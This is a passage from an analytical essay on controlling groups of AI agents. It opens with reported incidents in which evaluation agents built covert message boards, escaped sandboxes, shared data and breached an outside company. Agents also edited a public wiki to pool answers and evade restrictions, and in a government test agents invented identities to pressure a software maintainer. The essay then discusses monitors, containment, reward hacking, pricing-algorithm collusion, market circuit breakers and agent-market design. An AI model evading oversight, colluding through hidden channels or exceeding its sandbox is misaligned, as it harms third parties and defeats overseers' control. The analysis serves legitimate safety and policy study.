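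OpenAI trains its models to work together through an official tool, and it believes that some of them generalised from this to communicating through improvised channels. In the run it reviewed, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly constant, so tracking that rate alone would have missed a sharp rise in serious cases, such as agents sharing data they were not supposed to share.

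The internal model was trained in a faulty environment, while the first message board was up and the package service offered a way onto the internet. When OpenAI wiped the service in July, it removed the old messages but not what the model had learned from working there. New agents rebuilt the board within two days, using a different method. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) rightly treats the earlier events as missed warnings, but they may also have helped cause the July attack.

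According to OpenAI, agents with larger reasoning budgets joined the message board more often. Because OpenAI set the budgets, this is better evidence of a cause than the link between task difficulty and joining, provided the company didn't give larger budgets to agents with harder tasks. A smaller budget would have left agents less time to find the board. But OpenAI gave some agents far larger budgets than customers can buy because it wanted to see the most the models could do, and a cap would have prevented that.

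About 95% of the attackers ran on the internal model, but most of the agents in the evaluation might have run on it too, so this figure is weak evidence about which model's agents were more inclined to join the attack. Comparing the two models would require knowing how many agents on each had the chance to find the board.

### A hundredfold reduction

After the July evaluation, OpenAI built a test that measures how often a model compromises systems outside its task while working on ExploitGym. In preliminary experiments, the rate was more than 100 times lower when the model ran with the harness and system prompt that OpenAI uses in its products than with the short, generic prompts it had used to evaluate research models. OpenAI writes that the rate "can" fall this far, so the reduction may have been smaller under other conditions. Nobody repeated the July evaluation itself with one condition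 changed, and this test is the nearest substitute.

This change restricts the agent without retraining it. The production prompt includes a written rule to stay within bounds, like those in the delegation study. The harness may also enforce permissions through checks that the model cannot ignore. Because OpenAI changed both together, we can't tell from the result whether the agents stopped trying or the software blocked them. The tasks stayed the same, presumably including the impossible ones, so the reduction is good evidence that bad incentives alone did not make the attack inevitable.

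Making each agent less likely to attack can still leave a dangerous group. Suppose 5% of agents would compromise outside systems when given the generic prompt, but only 0.05% would in the production setup. Among 20,000 agents, the expected number falls from 1,000 to 10. Ten such agents would be much less dangerous than 1,000, particularly if they couldn't contact each other, but the risk of a breach would not necessarily fall a hundredfold, because one agent's discovery can help many others. In July, one agent found the Hugging Face credentials that hundreds of others then used.

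OpenAI could have used such a prompt in July without spoiling the test, since a model told to leave other companies alone can still attack its assigned target. But OpenAI couldn't have measured the model's skill with the classifiers in place, because they would have flagged the work on ExploitGym itself as unsafe.

OpenAI also tested a measure that combines the two strategies on records of the attack. In its coding product, a second model can review any action that needs special permission, then block it or ask the user. This reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each record that OpenAI tested. The test was easier than a live attack, however, because the agents in the records couldn't adapt to the reviewer.

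### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI's first steps removed both the environment and the model. On 20 July, it blocked ExploitGym from running and cut off research sandboxes' access to the package service, which it later removed from the sandboxes completely. By 23 July, it had shut down nearly all work with the internal model's family. On 25 July, it stopped all training and use of the model itself and of models derived from it, and on 29 July it shut down one remaining version from the family. GPT-5.6 Sol stayed in use. OpenAI had never planned to release the internal model, so it lost less by withdrawing it than it would have by withdrawing a product.

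OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for successful actions, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Virtualization Review's *OpenAI Slows Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach, Adds New Safeguards* reports that the company's largest planned run was still on hold on 18 August. The pause kept OpenAI from training a stronger model in the same faulty environment while it made repairs, though a pause does not by itself make any model safer.

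Most of the lasting changes to the environment concern information and access. OpenAI is putting risky workloads behind two independent layers of network controls and removing shared services that agents could use to pass messages or escape. It is also planting decoys to detect intruders, as Graber suggests.

OpenAI now monitors all training and evaluation that involves tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. Automated systems read the agents' reasoning and actions and are meant to alert staff within 30 minutes. If staff cannot confirm within another 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers.

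OpenAI says this system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. It might well have, but a tool also raised an alert in June, and people let the evaluation continue. The new rule about pausing may therefore matter more than the faster alert, because staff now need a reason to let a run continue, which they didn't in June.

To restrict the agents themselves, OpenAI is adding training data about unauthorised access and rewards that discourage models from exploiting weaknesses in their tasks and graders. It is also training agents to resist messages that arrive through unverified channels, though they may then dismiss useful messages too. Anderson adds that simply penalising bad behaviour during training can teach a model to hide it if the behaviour still earns a high reward.

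OpenAI's plan gives much less attention to broken tasks. Its four parts cover security, monitoring, alignment and incident response, and none is devoted to finding impossible tasks or telling agents how OpenAI will score their work on them. OpenAI says it tries to repair faulty training tasks but can't catch them all at such a scale. It could also give credit to agents that correctly report a task as impossible. Without that credit, an agent that reports honestly gets the same score as one that gives up too early, and an agent that cheats successfully scores higher than both.

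### A second message board and a British test

Two other cases help to separate the causes. On 4 September, Sydney Von Arx and three other researchers reported a different message board, used by agents that they traced to OpenAI. Their report is titled *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* (Willison 2026, *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*). The agents were answering timed questions by searching the web. Their access was supposed to let them read pages but not change them, but they found a German wiki that they could edit. Between 11 May and 2 July, agents using 3,103 names made 14,666 edits there, according to TechSpot. They pooled answers, predicted coming questions and shared ways to get around their restrictions.

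*OpenAI's AI agents secretly ran their own message board* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI has acknowledged that the agents were its own. Volunteers found more such sites within days, according to *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (Axios, 2026).

In *OpenAI and the Wiki Incident*, Mowshowitz (2026) cites visits to the wiki from OpenAI addresses as evidence that the company knew of this board before the Hugging Face attack, and criticises it for leaving the board out of the METR and Redwood investigation. The July agents began their messages with a prefix that Mowshowitz traces to the wiki. OpenAI had erased its own service in the meantime, so the model may have learned the habit and kept it, although agents with internet access could also have picked it up from the wiki.

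The wiki agents had harmless tasks and no reason to practise hacking, so agents can start communicating in secret without being given impossible hacking tasks. But their tasks were timed and scored, which gave them something to gain from sharing answers, so the case doesn't rule out incentives as a cause. It also shows that a different setting can prevent break-ins. The wiki agents experimented with ways round security, but nobody has reported that they broke into a company as the ExploitGym agents did.

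The second case comes from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. Between 25 and 28 July, it ran 122 attempts at two hacking challenges and found 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, according to its technical report, which Willison quotes. *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (Schneier, 2026) attributes 17 of them to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two to GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and invented online identities to pressure its maintainer, who refused the code. Out-Law News reports that the institute knows of no real-world harm.

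AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the institute deliberately gave its agents open internet access and switched off some safety filters. The Mythos 5 agents therefore didn't have to break through any restrictions to get online. They still found each other, using public code repositories to coordinate across separate runs and sharing accounts that other agents had created. This makes it less likely that the behaviour comes from something peculiar to OpenAI's training. But the institute is unsure how far the model recognised that it was dealing with real people, and an agent that thinks it is in an exercise may behave worse than it otherwise would.

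After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic checked its own records and found three similar incidents. Anthropic had told Claude models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error let them reach real systems. One older model carried on after recognising that its target was probably real, while a newer research model stopped. Virtualization Review describes these as cases of models pursuing an authorised goal and reaching real systems when containment fails, but the difference between the two models suggests that containment is only part of the explanation.

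### Containment, incentives or disposition

The simplest argument is that the attack was a failure of containment. Without the package service, the July agents would have had no known way to meet or to reach Hugging Face. Better containment could have prevented this breach without any change in the agents' goals. But OpenAI had repaired its containment only days earlier, and the agents were skilled enough to find more unknown flaws. The argument also can't explain why so many agents tried to get out, and it doesn't apply to the British test.

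The incentives explain much of that effort. Agents with unsolved tasks dominated the board, and nearly all the attackers hoped to learn about the scorer. An agent that cares only about its own score shouldn't ruin its task for others, but many of the agents that volunteered to do so thought they were already disqualified. They had little to lose, so even a slight regard for the group could have been enough to motivate them. Incentives are a weaker explanation for agents that joined with no clear benefit in view or because another agent had assigned them a job.

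A trained disposition would better explain those agents' behavior. Training had rewarded both shortcuts and improvised communication, and OpenAI's production setup made a hundredfold difference on the same tasks, which also shows how much the disposition depended on context. Anderson argues that a strong desire for reward in one setting was enough once others were acting on it too. Anderson also warns that agents that found the board had usually already begun looking for ways to cheat, so the group may have influenced them less than the rush to join suggests.

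The most convincing account combines the last two. Faulty training tasks rewarded models for getting around obstacles, and faulty evaluation tasks gave them a reason to do it again, this time alongside hundreds of other agents. Because containment was weak, the resulting harm reached Hugging Face. If this account is right, repairing the training environment also changes the agent, and a developer that retrains the model without fixing the faulty tasks will keep producing the problem.

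This account rests on one well-documented attack and a few partial parallels. The attack shows that such a group can form and do real damage, which no simulation had shown. It doesn't show how often this would happen, because nobody has counted the evaluations in which agents had the same opportunities and didn't take them. It also doesn't show which causes mattered most, because they were all present together.

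OpenAI could test the possible causes separately by running the same model again on a closed network and changing one thing each time. It could remove the unsolved tasks, tell agents accurately how it will score them, give each agent its own package service, or add the production prompt. OpenAI has locked the internal model in restricted storage but has not said that it destroyed it, so the experiment is still possible. The new runs would need much better containment than the original evaluation had.

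## Pricing and trading algorithms in real markets

Real markets offer better comparisons than a single incident like the July attack, because governments and exchanges have both changed market rules and limited individual programs while thousands of automated sellers and traders kept running. Most of these programs are much simpler than a language model. A pricing program sets a price, and a trading algorithm may follow a rule that fits in one sentence. They don't recruit one another or tamper with records, so a market rule that fails with them is unlikely to work with AI agents.

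### Pricing software at German petrol stations

Since August 2013, German petrol stations have had to report every price change to a public database in real time. The policy was a response to high prices and fears of tacit collusion, and it was meant to help drivers find cheap fuel. The database also lets a station's software read every rival's price at once. Software that learns from past prices and sales became widely available to stations in 2017. Many stations adopted a program from one outside developer, a2i Systems, according to Harrington (2024).

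*Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) was the first study of how pricing software affects competition in a real market. Fuel stations don't disclose whether they use the software, so the researchers inferred it from prices, using a method described in Clark and Ershov (2023). They looked for abrupt changes in how often a station changed its price, how fast it reacted to rivals, and how strongly its prices followed crude oil and the local weather. If the sharpest changes in at least two of these four measures fell within four weeks of each other, they counted the station as an adopter. By this test, about 20% of stations adopted the software, mostly in the summer of 2017.

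Stations that adopted the software may differ from other stations in ways that also affect profit, such as having a better manager. The researchers therefore predicted each station's adoption from the share of its brand's stations that had adopted, since support from headquarters makes the software cheaper but doesn't depend on one station's manager. By this method, adoption raised margins, the gap between retail and wholesale prices, by about 15%.

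Stations without a local competitor gained nothing. In areas with two or three stations, margins rose only if all of them adopted, and then by almost 40%. In an earlier version of the paper, by Assad, Clark and colleagues (2021), margins in areas with two stations didn't change when only one adopted, but rose by 3.2 cents a litre, or 38%, when both did, though only after about a year. That version used three habits instead of four to identify adopters, counted 30% of stations as adopters and put the average effect at 9%. The average therefore depends on how the researchers identify adopters, while the result for areas where every station adopts barely changed between versions.

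The theory of repeated games suggests why one adopter is not enough. Suppose two stations share the profit equally, and δ is again the weight on the next day's profit. If a rival takes *T* days to respond to a price cut, keeping the price high pays when

$$\delta^{T}\ge \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

If the other station responds to a price cut after one day, a station will keep its price high only if it gives tomorrow's profit at least half the weight of today's (δ ≥ 0.5). If the response comes after an hour, it will do so even if it gives tomorrow's profit a millionth of the weight of today's. But if only one station has the software, it can still undercut the other until the other reacts.

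The stations' behaviour fits this account. Where both stations had adopted pricing algorithms, each became more likely to respond immediately to a rival's price cut by cutting its own price, but no more likely to follow a price rise. Adopters were identified partly by their quick reactions, which could explain some of the increase in speed but not the difference between cuts and rises. The year's delay suggests that the algorithms had to learn that undercutting is unprofitable.

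This is strong evidence of an effect on competition, but not proof of collusion, and nobody outside the companies knows whether the stations in an area used the same program. Requiring different programs might restore competition if shared software is the cause, but not if separate programs each learned to match price cuts. Clark and Ershov suggest a census of pricing software and tests in which an authority runs a program through simulated price cuts and flags it if it punishes them. People may also disrupt collusive pricing. In the laboratory study *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025), participants who could choose whether to adopt an algorithm often overrode or undercut it, and prices showed little sign of collusion.

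### One price rise a day

German petrol stations had been changing prices more than 20 times a day. On 1 April 2026, Germany limited them to one price increase a day, at noon, though they may still cut prices at any time. The rule restricts each seller, like the cap of one price change a day in the pricing game, but it applies to the whole market at once.

*Predictable Prices, Higher Margins?* (Jung, Schildknecht and colleagues, 2026) compared the two weeks before the change with the two weeks after. Petrol margins rose by 5 to 6 cents a litre, and diesel margins didn't change significantly. Prices peaked once a day instead of seven or eight times, so drivers could rely on cheap fuel in the late morning.

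The rule may have weakened competition by making price cuts harder to reverse. A station that cuts its price at two in the afternoon can't raise it until noon the next day, while its rivals can match the cut within minutes. The rule also gives all stations the same time to raise prices. A theoretical study, *Strategic Pricing and Consumer Welfare under One-Sided Price Regulation* (2026), likewise concludes that such rules don't necessarily lower prices and may raise them.

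But the evidence for a lasting increase is weak. The rule covered every station from the same day, which left no comparison group, and a war in Iran was disrupting fuel prices at the time. The effect also faded within the two weeks. In a reply to the Bundestag, the German government reported that the gap between retail and wholesale prices had peaked on 1 and 8 April and then fallen to about its late-March level.

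Austria has had a similar rule since 2011, and the evidence on how it affects prices is mixed. Unlike Germany, which publishes every station's prices, Austria publishes only those of the cheaper half, which gives each station a reason to price low enough to be listed. Two countries can therefore put the same limit on sellers and get different results because they publish different price information.

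Enforcing the German rule is comparatively easy because stations report their own prices. Tageblatt's *Hunderte Tankstellen wegen Preisverstößen bestraft* (2026) reports that authorities had penalised hundreds of stations by July. That month the federal cartel office found far fewer of the price swings the rule targeted, according to its release *Weitergabe der Energiesteuersenkung* (2026). But the lower prices drivers wanted had not arrived by September, when the rule's possible repeal came up in the upper house, as ntv's *Wird die 12-Uhr-Regel an Tankstellen wieder abgeschafft?* (2026) describes.

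### RealPage and California's law on shared algorithms

The petrol stations' software could work with public prices. RealPage, a Texas company, sells software that recommends rents to landlords. The US Justice Department sued it in August 2024, accusing it of using confidential data from competing landlords to make those recommendations. The department proposed a settlement in November 2025 in which RealPage pays no damages and admits no wrongdoing, Newsday reports.

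The department also settled with Greystar, a user of the software that manages more than 820,000 rental units. A judge has approved that settlement, according to Courthouse News. California's AB 325, which took effect on 1 January 2026, applies more generally to "common pricing algorithms". The three measures limit different things.

| Measure | Software | Data | Conduct of users |
|---|---|---|---|
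| RealPage settlement | Remove or redesign features that held back rent cuts or aligned competitors' rents | No confidential data from rivals when recommending a rent; confidential training data must be at least 12 months old | No discussion of confidential trends or pricing strategies at RealPage's meetings about the software |
| Greystar settlement | No direct limit | No direct limit on RealPage | Stop using software that relies on rivals' confidential data |
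| AB 325 | No ban on any type of program | No ban on any type of data | No use of a shared algorithm as part of a conspiracy, and no coercing others to adopt its prices |

The RealPage settlement mainly changes the flow of information. National Mortgage Professional's *RealPage Settles With Justice Department In Software Steering Suit* reports that it bars the software from modeling geographic effects more finely than a whole state, so the software can't learn how landlords in one city move rents together. The law firm Baker McKenzie (2025) also lists a ban on identical recommendations to different owners in the same market. According to the Justice Department, a court-appointed monitor checks compliance. This lets the authorities see inside the software, which they could not do with a closed AI model.

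These limits would not have prevented what Assad and colleagues found, because the German stations could see one another's public prices. Landlords also advertise many of their rents. Removing confidential data makes discounts and occupancy harder to see, but a program that has learned to match visible price cuts can still match them.

Nobody seems to have published an estimate of the settlement's effect on rents. *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters* (Strupp, 2026) reports that in November 2026 a federal court approved payments of nearly $360 million to renters in a separate class action. The payments are compensation for rents paid between 2018 and 2025, and the defendants deny wrongdoing, so the sum is weak evidence of the size of any overcharge and can't show what has happened to rents since 2025. Several states are still pursuing their own claims. RealPage argues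 that the federal settlement makes those claims moot, and Law360's *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims* describes the states' reply.

AB 325 defines a common pricing algorithm as a method that two or more people use and that relies on "competitor data" to influence a price. As the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke quotes it, the definition is not limited to confidential data, so it might cover two sellers that run on the same language model and read each other's listings. They would break the law only if they had also conspired or if someone had coerced them. An analysis on Mondaq concludes that the law may add little in practice to what California's main antitrust statute already covered. According to the law firm Paul Weiss, the law does not affect businesses that use their own pricing tools.

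The law may matter more for enforcement. Plaintiffs no longer have to plead facts suggesting that the sellers did not act independently, so more cases can proceed. A companion law, SB 763, raises the penalties. In the deterrence condition *pS* ≥ Δπ, the first change may raise *p* and the second raises *S*. Neither law covers tacit collusion between programs that nobody told to collude, and both are too new for anyone to have measured their effect on prices.

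### How the Flash Crash and the Knight Capital loss happened

Trading algorithms can do harm within minutes, much faster than pricing algorithms. On 6 May 2010, US share prices were already down more than 4% when they fell a further 5 to 6% within minutes and then recovered almost as fast. The two US market regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), traced the start to one investor's algorithm, which was selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, a kind of bet on the S&P 500 share index, worth over $4 billion. According to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, the algorithm was set to sell at a rate of 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time.

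Nine percent sounds cautious, but the algorithm's own sales raised the volume. High-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and resell within seconds, bought the contracts and passed them among themselves. According to the regulators' joint report, these firms traded more than 27,000 contracts in one stretch of 14 seconds and ended it holding only about 200 more than before. Suppose other trading amounts to *B* contracts a minute and each contract the algorithm sells changes hands *k* times within the minute. If this continues, total volume settles at

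$$V=\frac{B}{1-0.09k}.$$

Volume settles at 1.8 times *B* when *k* is 5, and at ten times *B* when *k* is 10. When *k* is above 11.1, volume never settles, and the algorithm sells faster and faster until it runs out of contracts. A limit defined by the group's activity therefore stops restricting an agent when the agent's own actions drive that activity.

Bart Chilton, a CFTC commissioner, concluded that there was "no one culprit" for the 2010 flash crash. His statement *Crash Cart* (2010) describes nervous markets with few buyers, where arbitrage traders, who profit from price differences between markets, spread the disruption from one market to the next. More than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities were made at prices more than 60% away from their values moments before, and exchanges later cancelled them.

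The second case did not depend on interaction between firms. On 1 August 2012, a faulty software installation at the broker Knight Capital reactivated old code in the system that sent its orders to exchanges. While handling 212 small customer orders, the system made over 4 million trades in 45 minutes, according to the SEC's order. Knight lost more than $460 million. Its systems had sent staff 97 emails mentioning the error before the market opened, but nobody acted on them.

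### Pauses, price bands and batch auctions

Regulators and exchanges can respond to such failures by changing the market for everyone or by checking each trader. The table lists the main US measures of both kinds, plus batch auctions, which economists have proposed as a replacement for continuous trading.

| Measure | Whom it affects | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| Market-wide halt | Everyone trading US shares | Trading stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% below the previous close, and again at 13%; at 20% it stops for the day |
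| Price band | Everyone trading one share | Trades can't take place too far from the average price of the last five minutes, usually 5% for large companies; if the price stays at the edge for 15 seconds, trading pauses |
| Batch auction | Everyone in one market | The exchange collects orders for a short interval and fills them all at a single price |
| Pre-trade check | One broker and its customers | Software compares each order with limits on price, size and total exposure, and blocks it if it exceeds them |

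The best evidence for pauses comes from the Flash Crash. The exchange that runs E-mini trading automatically paused it for five seconds. Prices steadied when trading resumed and soon began to rise. This is only one case, and buyers might have returned anyway, but a pause can help when programs act faster than people can judge whether a price makes sense.

Pauses also change what traders do beforehand. Subrahmanyam (1994), in *Circuit Breakers and Market Volatility*, showed in a theoretical model that traders who fear a halt may sell earlier, which pushes the price towards the threshold. Economists call this the magnet effect. If the halt covers only one market, traders may also move to another. China introduced halts in January 2016. A 5% fall paused trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% fall closed the market for the day. The market hit both thresholds on two of the first four trading days, the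 second time within half an hour of opening, and the regulator suspended the system. Bad economic news was also driving prices down, so the halts were probably not the only cause of the falls.

Studies disagree on how common the magnet effect is. Cho and colleagues (2003) found that prices on Taiwan's exchange accelerated as they approached the upper daily limit. The evidence for this was weaker at the lower limit. Abad and Pascual (2007) found no magnet effect on the Spanish exchange, where hitting a limit led to a short auction instead of blocking further price movement for the day. Traders have less reason to rush to trade before a limit is hit if they know they can soon trade again.

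Hautsch and Horvath (2019), in *How Effective Are Trading Pauses?*, found that trading pauses on the US exchange Nasdaq helped traders find a new price, but that prices were more volatile and trading more expensive afterwards. Pauses can also interfere with one another. On 24 August 2015, US exchanges paused trading nearly 1,300 times, often in funds that hold baskets of shares. Because some securities were halted while others were still trading, traders found it harder to value the funds and bring their prices back into line.

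Batch auctions address the race for speed rather than falling prices. In continuous trading, the first order to arrive after news gets the trade, so firms spend heavily to be a few millionths of a second faster. If the exchange instead fills orders together every tenth of a second, a trader with a lead of 100 microseconds benefits only when the news arrives in the last 100 microseconds of the interval. This happens one time in a thousand, and otherwise the traders compete on price.

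Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015), who made the best-known case for batch auctions, showed that the typical price gap between two linked US markets lasted 97 milliseconds in 2005 but only 7 in 2011. The profit from each gap hardly changed, so faster trading had shortened the gaps without making them much less profitable. These findings are evidence of the problem, but they don't show how well auctions would solve it. Taiwan's exchange ran auctions every few seconds for years but switched to continuous trading in March 2020, so experience has not produced a consensus for batching.

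### Checking each trader's orders

A market-wide measure such as price bands would have been a poor defence against Knight's error, because price bands respond to price changes and Knight's problem was the number of shares it was buying and selling. The firm accumulated unwanted positions of about $6.65 billion in 154 stocks, many of which had not moved far enough in price to trigger a response.

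The SEC had already adopted a rule for this kind of failure in 2010. Its market access rule requires brokers to check orders before they reach an exchange and to block any that exceed preset limits or appear to be mistakes. Like the provenance guard in the delegation study, this check is an enforced permission, because it works regardless of the trading program's goal. The rule also makes brokers responsible for every order their customers' programs send.

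Knight had a risk-monitoring program and a $2 million internal limit on the account where the unwanted positions piled up. But Quimbee's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* explains that the monitor was not connected to the system that sent the orders, so exceeding a limit did not stop them. Knight paid a $12 million fine in the first case under the market access rule, according to Seward & Kissel's *SEC Fines Knight Capital $12 Million in First Ever Market Access Rule*. The fine was under 3% of what the error had already cost the firm. The risk of such losses was therefore a much stronger reason to install proper checks than the penalty was, but Knight still had not installed them.

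Such checks partly worked in a British case. In May 2022, a Citigroup trader in London meant to sell shares worth $58 million but entered an order for $444 billion. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority found that Citigroup's controls blocked $255 billion and let $189 billion through to a trading algorithm, which sold $1.4 billion of shares before the trader cancelled the order. Share prices fell across Europe. The trader could dismiss some warnings without reading them all, and no control rejected the whole order.

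These cases show how checks fail but not how often they succeed, because blocked orders rarely get news coverage. The rule also covers all US brokers, so there is no similar group without it to compare them with. Pre-trade checks can't detect a danger that arises only from the combination of many acceptable orders. In the Flash Crash, the seller wanted to sell all 75,000 contracts, and the traders reselling them to one another were each within their own limits.

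### What AI agents could borrow from exchanges

Pre-trade checks are the easiest of these measures to transfer. An operator can cap the number of requests an agent sends or the amount it spends, and enforce the cap before each action. Knight's experience suggests that operators should test whether the cap stops the agent, because a monitor that only reports a problem depends on somebody acting on the report. This was the case when OpenAI's tool raised an alert in June.

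Batching would suit agents that compete for shared computing capacity. If the job queue that Anthropic's agents flooded had collected requests for a minute and then allocated capacity at random, with one entry per agent, the agents would have gained nothing by repeating requests.

Trading halts are harder to apply to other groups of agents because they need a number that shows when the group is in trouble. Markets have prices for this, but a group of coding agents has no equivalent, although an operator could pause it after a sudden rise in messages, blocked actions or connections to an unfamiliar server. If the agents know the threshold, they may rush to finish before reaching it or stay just below it. A language model can work out these tactics from a written description of the halt, without having experienced one.

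Exchanges also have advantages that most groups of agents lack. Each exchange has one operator that can stop trading, admits only known members, and records every order. In the US, halts and price bands now apply across all exchanges, so traders cannot avoid them by moving to another one. A company that runs all its agents on its own machines could create similar conditions. The agents on the German wiki, by contrast, used thousands of names on a site whose owner had never agreed to host them, and nobody could halt the group.

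Even with complete records, investigations of trading on exchanges can take months or years. The regulators needed almost five months to explain the Flash Crash, partly because the records came from many separate markets. US prosecutors took nearly five years to charge Navinder Sarao, a London trader whose deceptive orders they said had contributed to the crash. Investigators of AI agents would have to reconstruct conversations and copied files as well as orders.

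Exchanges could also undo some of the damage by cancelling trades. A pause that comes a few minutes too late is a much bigger problem for agents with access to confidential data than it was for traders in 2010, because nobody can reverse the download of a private code repository.

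## Who can carry out each strategy

Four kinds of actors share control over most groups of AI agents: the companies that develop the models, the firms that deploy the agents, the operators of the platforms and protocols that agents use to interact, and governments. Traders on an exchange, by contrast, have a single operator in charge.

| Actor | How it can restrict agents | How it can change the environment | What it can see | What it gains or loses by acting |
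|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Train refusals, add classifiers, limit access, withdraw a model | Only where it runs the agents itself | Traffic to the models it hosts | Avoids blame for misuse, but may lose customers to less restricted rivals |
| Firm that deploys agents | Set instructions, tools, permissions and budgets | Choose which of its own agents work together and what they share | Full logs of its own agents, but only the outward behaviour of others | Prevents costly errors, but gives up profit if it prevents collusion |
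| Platform or protocol operator | Cap requests, suspend accounts | Set entry rules, fines, rankings, information flow and halts | Everything that passes through the platform, but not the models' internals or outside channels | Wins users' trust, but may lose fees and traffic |
| Government | Require approval, limit capabilities, block a model | Apply competition law, market rules and liability | What companies report or the law obliges them to disclose | Protects the public, but may slow an industry it wants to support |

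### Developers and the firms that deploy agents

Only the developer of a hosted model can change every agent that runs on it, wherever those agents are working. But the developer sees just what passes through its own models, so it may learn nothing about agents in the same group that run on other models.

Restrictions can also make a product slower and more expensive. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) warn in *Distributional AGI Safety* that agents without rigorous safety checks could outcompete agents that have them, which would push developers to do less checking. They suggest safety certificates that buyers would pay extra for. Certificates could work for agents that might damage their own user's business, since the buyer gains from the protection. They would work less well for pricing agents, because a firm has little reason to pay extra for an agent that won't collude on its behalf.

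Developers also try to shape the rules that will bind them. In October 2026, Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim argued that the draft served the company's business interests and might make it legally harder to stop the release of a dangerous model (*Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, 2026). Anthropic said it would revise the bill (Stanciuc, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, 2026).

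A firm that deploys agents knows a lot about its own part of a group, because it writes the instructions, grants the tools and can read the logs. Whether it uses this control for safety depends largely on who would be harmed. Even a firm that stands to lose heavily may neglect its checks, as Knight Capital did, and a firm that profits from collusion has less reason to prevent it.

A firm can enforce one rule across agents bought from different developers. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) built a system for this in *OpenAgentFlow*. Like SafeFlow, it can catch private data that leaks through a series of ordinary steps, such as when one agent reads payroll figures and another includes them in an email to a customer.

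The software checks every pending action before it takes effect. It first converts the action into a common format, whether the agent is clicking on a screen or calling a tool, and applies fixed rules about what each agent may do. It then compares the action's contents with protected values it saw earlier in the session, so it can recognise when an email contains a phone number from the contacts list. If the case is still unclear, the software assesses the action's meaning and may pass it on for a final review. On a public set of 1,220 test cases, the system caught 96.6% of unsafe actions and wrongly intervened in 2.0% of safe ones. Chen and colleagues could also add rules after deployment without changing any agent.

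The system can check only the actions that pass through it. A firm can route its own agents' actions through the system, but not those of a customer's or a competitor's agents.

### A market built for agents

A platform operator can set conditions for every agent it admits. Tomašev and colleagues, a Google DeepMind group that includes Krier, propose that agents trade and delegate tasks inside markets built for the purpose. They worry that a network of agents could learn to do everything people can do before any single agent can, and they call this "patchwork AGI" (artificial general intelligence). In their example, four agents produce a financial report that none of them could produce alone. One coordinates the work, a second searches for news and company filings, a third extracts the figures and a fourth analyses them.

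To enter the market, an agent would need an unforgeable identifier linked to its verified legal owner. Any agents it helped to create would need one too. It would register a role, such as data analyst, which would determine the tools and databases it could use. Before accepting a task with serious consequences, it might have to deposit a bond.

Inside the market, agents would reach outside data only through approved gateways, and people would check important outputs before they affected the real world. The operator would record transactions and decisions in a log that it can add to but not delete from. Each entry would contain a code computed from the previous entry, so if an old entry were changed, the code in the next one would no longer match. Agents would also pay for the trouble they cause others. For example, an agent that added text to a shared database would pay a high fee if 95%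 of the text was already there, because duplicates make everyone else's searches less accurate and more expensive.

If an independent AI overseer found that an agent had acted maliciously or negligently, the agent would forfeit its bond and could lose its identifier. Automatic circuit breakers would respond to signs of wider trouble, such as a sudden rise in transactions. They would first slow particular agents and could eventually pause all nonessential activity.

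The identity requirement matters most because the penalties are easy to escape without it. Suppose an agent's owner earns $3 when the agent breaks a rule, and the operator always catches and bans the agent. If a new account costs $1, the owner still gains $2 each time. Banning the owner would prevent this until the owner found another name to use.

A bond helps because the operator holds the money before anything goes wrong. But an operator that rarely detects violations needs a very large bond, just as it would need a very large fine. Honest agents would have to deposit the same amount, which would favour large firms.

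Tomašev and colleagues want operators to keep their monitoring thresholds secret and to vary them, since agents would otherwise stay just below them. But a penalty deters only agents that expect it, so an operator could publish what it forbids and the penalty, and hide only how it detects violations.

The proposal also restricts the agents. Before entry, each agent would have to show that it resists attacks and that authorised people can stop it, and its developer would have to align it. Tomašev and colleagues intend market design, agent safety, monitoring and outside regulation to back one another up, but this works only if they fail for different reasons. Using copies of one AI model for every check would remove much of the benefit, as it would with the AI critics in Drexler's proposal.

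The protocols that connect agents are more developed than these safeguards. The Model Context Protocol links models to tools and data, and Agent2Agent lets agents communicate with one another. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that many of their proposed measures still need development, and that the network of agents could grow faster than the safeguards. Researchers have built some parts of these safeguards, such as OpenAgentFlow's audit record, but the Agent2Agent prototype that Donno and colleagues tested still lacked the reliable record that the proposed market depends on.

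An operator has reasons both for and against building such a market. Users may prefer a place where someone is accountable for every agent, but each fee and identity check gives some of them a reason to move to a platform with looser rules. An operator that takes a share of each sale may also gain from high prices.

### Borrowing from competition policy

Competition authorities have spent decades trying to break up cartels. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI* sorts the methods people use against collusion into sanctions, leniency, monitoring, market design and governance, and proposes an equivalent of each for AI agents.

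Sanctions can go beyond fines. An Australian court fined two waste companies for agreeing on prices and also banned their former chief executives from managing corporations for five years. The World Bank bars colluding firms from its projects. A platform could similarly take away an agent's communication channels or shared memory, keep it out of valuable transactions, and exclude it permanently if it broke the rules again. These penalties restrict the agent, but the platform can impose them without access to the model.

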